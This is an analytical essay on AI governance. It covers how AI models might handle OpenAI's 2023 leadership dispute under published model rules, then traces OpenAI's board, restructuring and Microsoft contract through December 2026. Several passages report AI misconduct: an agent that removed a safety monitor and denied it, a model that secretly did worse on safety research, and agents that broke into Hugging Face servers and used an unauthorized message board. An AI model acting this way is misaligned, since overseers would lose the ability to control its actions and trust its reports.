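Passivity would have helped the board much less in the dispute it actually had. In November 2023 the directors wanted the staff to work for Shear, and the staff refused. If Claude had judged the staff to be insiders bypassing the process and stopped helping them, it would have removed even more labor from a company the directors were trying to keep running. A model that stops when it sees illegitimate orders protects people who want to prevent something, but it does little for a legitimate authority whose decisions nobody will carry out.

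A legitimate order can still be wrong. Under the constitution, Claude may openly refuse a seriously unethical instruction, as a conscientious objector might. The staff objected to the board dismissing a chief executive without explaining why, which is bad management but would fall well short of that standard.

### A copy in a partner's hands

If Microsoft had started its own copy of the AI for Altman's new team, the written rules would have mattered only as far as training had made them part of the model. The copy would have kept its trained behavior, including ranking system messages above others. But whoever runs the software labels where each message comes from, so Microsoft could have marked its own instructions as coming from OpenAI, and nothing in the messages would have shown otherwise.

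Microsoft could also have retrained the copy to follow different rules. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that Microsoft published its own rulebook for AI in September 2026. A copy of an OpenAI model retrained on that text would treat Microsoft's document, rather than OpenAI's, as its highest authority.

Under Anthropic's rule, a copy of Claude whose weights have been stolen should stop cooperating, but a partner with a license has not stolen them. Nadella said on Monday, 20 November, that Microsoft had all the rights and capability it needed. If he was correct, a copy working for Altman at Microsoft might have been legitimate, but if the license did not cover that use, it was closer to theft. Claude would have had to read the contract to know whether the use was licensed.

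If a copy did decide that its new owner was illegitimate, it should refuse to work but not resist retraining. Microsoft had the engineers and computers to retrain it, so its refusal would at best have delayed the new laboratory by however long the retraining took.

### The text and the model

These rules describe what a model should do, but OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin reports. OpenAI gives several reasons. Training can lag behind a change in the text or teach a model something that contradicts it. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Training also cannot cover every case, because unusual ones appear only when very many people use a model.

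A fight over who runs the company is an extremely unusual case. The Spec relies partly on sample conversations, each usually showing a good and a bad reply, and OpenAI tries to place them near difficult boundaries. Mowshowitz thinks many of the new ones fail to do this because several considerations all support the same answer, so neither a reader nor a model learns what to do when they conflict. An example with two chief executives giving opposite orders would avoid that problem, although OpenAI would have to decide which reply is right.

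Evidence from real models also gives some reason to doubt that they simply obey. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had removed a safety monitor and denied it. The following month OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Neither incident involved a struggle between people, but a model that can quietly do less than people ask could do the same in one, and the side it was failing might blame its opponents.

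The documents also may not cover the models that a leadership dispute would involve. OpenAI says the Spec sets out the intended behavior of the models that power its products, and Anthropic's constitution covers its mainline, general-purpose models. A company may use its most capable system only internally for months before releasing it. It may well train that system on the same rules, but the public documents do not guarantee this, and outsiders cannot test a model they cannot access.

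### A process as principal

Anthropic's choice to give final authority to a process has considerable advantages. A process can continue when the leader changes. If an AI were loyal to Sam Altman personally, it would be defying OpenAI as soon as the board dismissed him. An AI loyal to OpenAI's official process would only need to learn that the process had produced a different chief executive. A process also usually involves several people and leaves records, so it would be harder for one person to capture or fake than a password.

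A rule of following the official process would have decided part of the November dispute. On the Saturday, Altman's supporters argued that he should be chief executive, but nobody seriously argued that he still was. An AI that followed the official process should have refused to treat him as chief executive until the board reappointed him, however many colleagues wanted him back. It should also have been skeptical when Murati rehired him on her own authority.

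People on each side of a serious dispute claim to represent the official process, so telling an AI to follow that process would not have settled whom it should obey in November 2023. The directors had four signatures and authority under the bylaws. Murati, whom they had appointed, did not trust the process they had followed. The executives said that the directors were violating their fiduciary duty, which, if true, would have meant that the board was abusing the process.

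Of these claims, the directors' was by far the strongest under the bylaws, and an AI that read the bylaws carefully would probably have said so. But Murati also complained about the process, because the directors had not heard Altman's side or finished an investigation. Lawyers could argue for months about whether a valid vote without a fair hearing counts as an official process, but the AI would have had to decide by noon on Friday.

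A company could reduce the problem by naming the bodies that make up the process, listing what each may decide, and saying how an AI should verify a decision, for instance by checking signatures that no executive controls. It could also say what the AI should keep doing while it is uncertain who is in charge. But more specific rules go out of date sooner when the company changes its structure, as OpenAI has since done. Somebody then has to update them, and in a dispute each side would want to make the update itself.

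OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and so needs a body of rulings. In a country, courts that work for neither side make those rulings. OpenAI's own staff would make the rulings on the Spec, and they were one of the parties to the November 2023 dispute.

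## Control of OpenAI from 2024 to December 2026

The law firm WilmerHale came closest to giving an outside ruling on the 2023 dispute. The new board had hired it, but it could question both sides and read documents that few other people had seen.

### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI (2023) announced the choice of WilmerHale on 8 December. Over the next three months the firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

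The firm found that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their notice had accurately described the decision and the reasons for it. It was more critical of how they had carried out the dismissal, finding that they had hurried, given key stakeholders no warning, and neither completed an inquiry nor let Altman answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. The firm also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

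This finding supports Altman less than it may seem to, because a board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to do so. The dismissal could still have been either wise or foolish. The statement that Altman and Brockman were "the right leaders for OpenAI" came from Taylor, speaking for the directors after they had seen the findings.

According to the summary, the old board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. In later sworn testimony, however, Toner and Sutskever both described Altman misreporting what safety reviewers had approved. Both accounts can be true if the directors objected mainly to being misled, whatever the subject. Still, the summary gave readers in 2024 no indication that some of the disputed statements were about safety reviews.

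OpenAI did not publish the report itself, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the lawyers assessed Sutskever's memo, or whether they checked the second-hand stories in it. The departing directors had obtained an investigation, but apparently no promise that anyone outside OpenAI could read the report.

Altman regained his board seat the same month. The board elected three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. It also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. With such a hotline in 2023, the outside directors might have heard complaints from people besides Sutskever and Murati.

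Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, after less than eight months, while competition regulators were examining its ties to OpenAI. Microsoft would again have no one at board meetings to notice if the directors fell out with Altman.

### A committee that can stop a release

In September 2024 the board gave its Safety and Security Committee authority to oversee how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can demand extra safeguards, and can halt a release even when a model is within the company's own risk limits. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy lawyers critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found this encouraging but noted that the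 public does not know when or why the committee acted.

This power is real progress, because the outside directors of 2023 learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Staff can also easily comply with it, since they have to wait or add a safeguard. In November 2023, the board needed staff to keep working under a chief executive whom the staff did not want.

Ordinarily, however, Altman or someone he designates, not the committee, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group of staff assesses the risks and recommends safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The committee can step in, but only if it knows of a reason to.

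In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. Agents had been using an unauthorized internal message board since May. The campaign Not For Private Gain points out that nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew of the earlier escapes. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no evidence that any staff work for them.

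### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity working in areas such as health care and education. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, had begun a review that October. After she and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, pressed the company, it agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in charge.

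OpenAI's directors owed their duty to humanity, which cannot go to court to enforce it. But under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the capped-profit company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The restructuring removed the caps on profits and gave all the owners ordinary shares.

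According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group at the closing, a stake worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation will receive more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

OpenAI was still giving those percentages in June 2026, but the Foundation's and Microsoft's have probably shrunk, because new investors dilute existing ones. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion. But the Foundation's stake has gained value, and Not For Private Gain put it at close to $200 billion in September 2026.

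The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, called Class N, regardless of how much of the company it owns. As long as it keeps these shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with narrow exceptions, create other shares that carry a vote for directors.

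Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that the company's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carried one vote, a motion that the Foundation opposed would need about 90% of the other shares, based on shareholdings at the closing, so it could not pass without Microsoft's support. Even if it passed, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

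### What the attorneys general asked for

The two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in return for not objecting. Probably the most important is that the directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. They can weigh both on everything else. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation. Its chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group but can attend all the company's board meetings and see everything its directors regularly see.

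Under the agreement with California, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides any dispute over what is reasonable. If the directors had had this right in 2023, they could have asked for investigators to check Sutskever's memo before acting on it, although investigators borrowed from Altman's company might well have told him.

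The Foundation must also give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company. The notice must be complete, and one that arrives on a weekend counts from the next business day. In November 2023 the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic over a single weekend, but under this rule they could not have completed one for at least three weeks. The rule would not have delayed Altman's alternative, a mass move of employees to Microsoft, because that would not be a change of control.

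The Foundation has been slow to hire staff. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. Its known employees work on grants and general operations. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description is hard to reconcile with an agreement under which the nonprofit's committee oversees the company's safety.

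The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen considers the Foundation's control "illusory", because he sees no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's two delays are modest evidence against Weissman's view. The dismissal of Altman was arguably a much larger attempt to impose them, but on balance it would support Weissman's case. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is really hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

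### AGI and the Microsoft contract

In 2023 the nonprofit's board could decide that OpenAI had attained AGI, which would have denied Microsoft at least OpenAI's later technology. Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration by OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Willison (2026) traced the clause through successive announcements and found that the companies still described the process as unchanged in February 2026.

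Microsoft and OpenAI changed the contract again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Reaching AGI would therefore no longer end the payments. The announcement does not mention the expert panel or the research methods, so the panel's verdict may still affect Microsoft's access to those methods.

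The board thus lost probably its strongest right against Microsoft just as an occasion to use it was becoming more likely. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, the Foundation's directors will have the same say over that system as over any other model, through the safety committee and their power to replace the company's board.

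Microsoft gave up leverage as well. In 2023 OpenAI had to run everything on Azure, but it can now offer its products through any cloud provider. It also plans to buy a large amount of computing based on Amazon's own chips. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, so it would still be hurt if Microsoft suddenly cut it off, but Microsoft could no longer be sure that doing so would stop the whole company.

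### What Musk's lawsuit left undecided

In *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, Ruwitch (2026) reported from the trial in Oakland that Musk alleged Altman "stole a charity" by turning OpenAI into a for-profit giant. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late.

The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. OpenAI kept its new structure, and the attorneys general remained the outsiders best placed to enforce the Foundation's duties.

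The trial also revealed a new rule that makes the chief executive harder to dismiss. Under bylaws from October 2025, dismissing him requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was previously enough. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) attributes this to an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness. This account is second-hand, and the exact wording of the bylaws could matter a good deal.

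### The directors in December 2026

Taylor still chairs the Foundation's board. The other directors on OpenAI's June 2026 list are Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Seligman, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Adebayo Ogunlesi. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined in July. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain considers a possible conflict of interest. Only Altman and D'Angelo remain from the six-member 2023 board. Summers, whose vote Brad Smith had expected to decide Altman's future, is no longer a director.

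The eleventh director is Paul Christiano, whose definition of alignment assumes an operator with a single will. The OpenAI Foundation confirms that he has joined its board and its safety committee and will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and is an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from anything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

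Christiano was appointed in September, about a month before the deadline for a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. California's agreement specified a "current" director, and Christiano was new, but Delaware's version required only that there be two such directors.

The other nine directors sit on both boards. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors in 2025 as largely deferring to Altman. That was before Christiano joined, and the description may have been unfair to some of them. But even a director who disagrees with Altman about safety has to supervise decisions at the Foundation that he or she may have approved at the company.

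### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Directors can supervise the company only if employees tell them what is going wrong. In October 2026, a dispute broke out over how freely employees could do so, after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts on 9 October in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

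OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give more specific reasons.

The researchers disagreed in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was fired over how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems and, according to the letter, was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three "for prioritizing safety" over its near-term interests.

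Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing work the company assigned. Outsiders cannot judge whether there was a violation, or whether it was serious enough to justify dismissal, without seeing the messages. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, the directors will hear less about safety concerns, whoever was right about the three cases. In 2023 the outside directors learned of the disputed safety reviews largely because a few insiders were willing to send them documents.

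Employees still have some influence. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), published a week earlier, describes internal messages from a dispute that staff won against Brockman. As with the staff letter, employees seem to have the most influence when many of them care about the same thing.

### If the board dismissed Altman this month

If the directors decided in December 2026 that Altman had again misled them about safety and wanted to replace him as chief executive, he would have a better chance of preventing his dismissal than he had in 2023. Four directors' votes were enough to dismiss him then, and the staff and Microsoft undid the decision afterwards.

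If the bylaws work as Schizer described them, dismissing Altman would take the votes of six of the company's eight outside directors, so any three of them could keep him in office. Schizer thought Altman needed only two allies, but he was counting before the July appointments, and even then two was enough only if Altman's own vote counted. In 2023, Altman and Brockman needed just one of the other four directors to save Altman, and did not get one. The current board has formed since his return.

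The Foundation may have a way around the rule, because its board can replace the company's directors at any time. If this takes a simple majority, as it did for the nonprofit's own directors under the old bylaws, six of the board's 11 members would be enough. Kolter and Christiano vote there, so they would need four of the eight outside directors, instead of the six needed at the company. Together they could remove Altman's supporters from the company's board and let the remaining directors dismiss him. The directors of 2023 used much the same method when they removed Brockman from the board. It would be legal on these assumptions, but employees and investors would probably call it a coup, as they did in 2023.

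The table compares what each party could do then and now.

| | November 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **The board** | Four of six directors could dismiss the chief executive | Six of eight outside company directors, or probably six of 11 Foundation directors |
| **Altman** | Two votes out of six, counting Brockman's; strong support among staff | Three outside directors could save him at the company; decides on releases unless the committee intervenes |
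| **The employees** | About 770 people, nearly all ready to follow him to one employer | Thousands of people, with AI agents doing part of the work; hold shares without a profit cap |
| **Microsoft** | Exclusive license that excluded AGI; sole supplier of computing; could hire everyone | Roughly 27% at the last official count; non-exclusive license to 2032; one of several suppliers |

None of the other three parties could legally forbid the dismissal. The employees could still threaten to leave, and they would have at least as much money at stake as in 2023. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. A fight over the chief executive could delay the offering, much as the 2023 dismissal endangered the sale of employees' shares.

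Leaving together would be harder than in 2023, though. Microsoft expected then to pay about $25 billion to take on fewer than 800 people, when OpenAI was worth around $86 billion. OpenAI now has several times as many employees and is worth far more, so few companies could afford to match the value of everyone's shares. Employees could instead spread out among several competitors, which would damage OpenAI just as badly but would not give Altman a company to lead. The staff would also have less power if agents could do part of the work without them, though that would depend on who could give the agents orders.

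Microsoft would have less reason to rescue anyone, because it can use OpenAI's models until 2032 whoever runs the company, and its stake gives it an interest in keeping OpenAI intact. It might still offer Altman a job to stop Amazon or Google from hiring him. Its shares would not help it reinstate him, because even if a vote removed directors, the Foundation would appoint their replacements.

The attorneys general would be in a stronger position than in 2023, but they have no veto over who runs OpenAI. The 21-day notice would not apply, since the Foundation would still control the company. They could sue if they thought the directors had neglected the mission, but a suit would be unlikely to succeed in time to reverse the decision. They might be more useful to the board as witnesses. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, so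 a board that was losing confidence in Altman could tell a public official months before it acted. When Kwon told the directors in 2023 that they were violating their duty, the board had nobody outside the dispute who could tell the staff otherwise.

Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) described another dismissal of him as possible in theory but extremely unlikely, because he had much tighter control of the nonprofit's board. Since then, Christiano's arrival and the committee's delays have given some reason to think the directors are more independent than that. As far as the public knows, they have not yet had to show that independence in a decision Altman strongly opposed.
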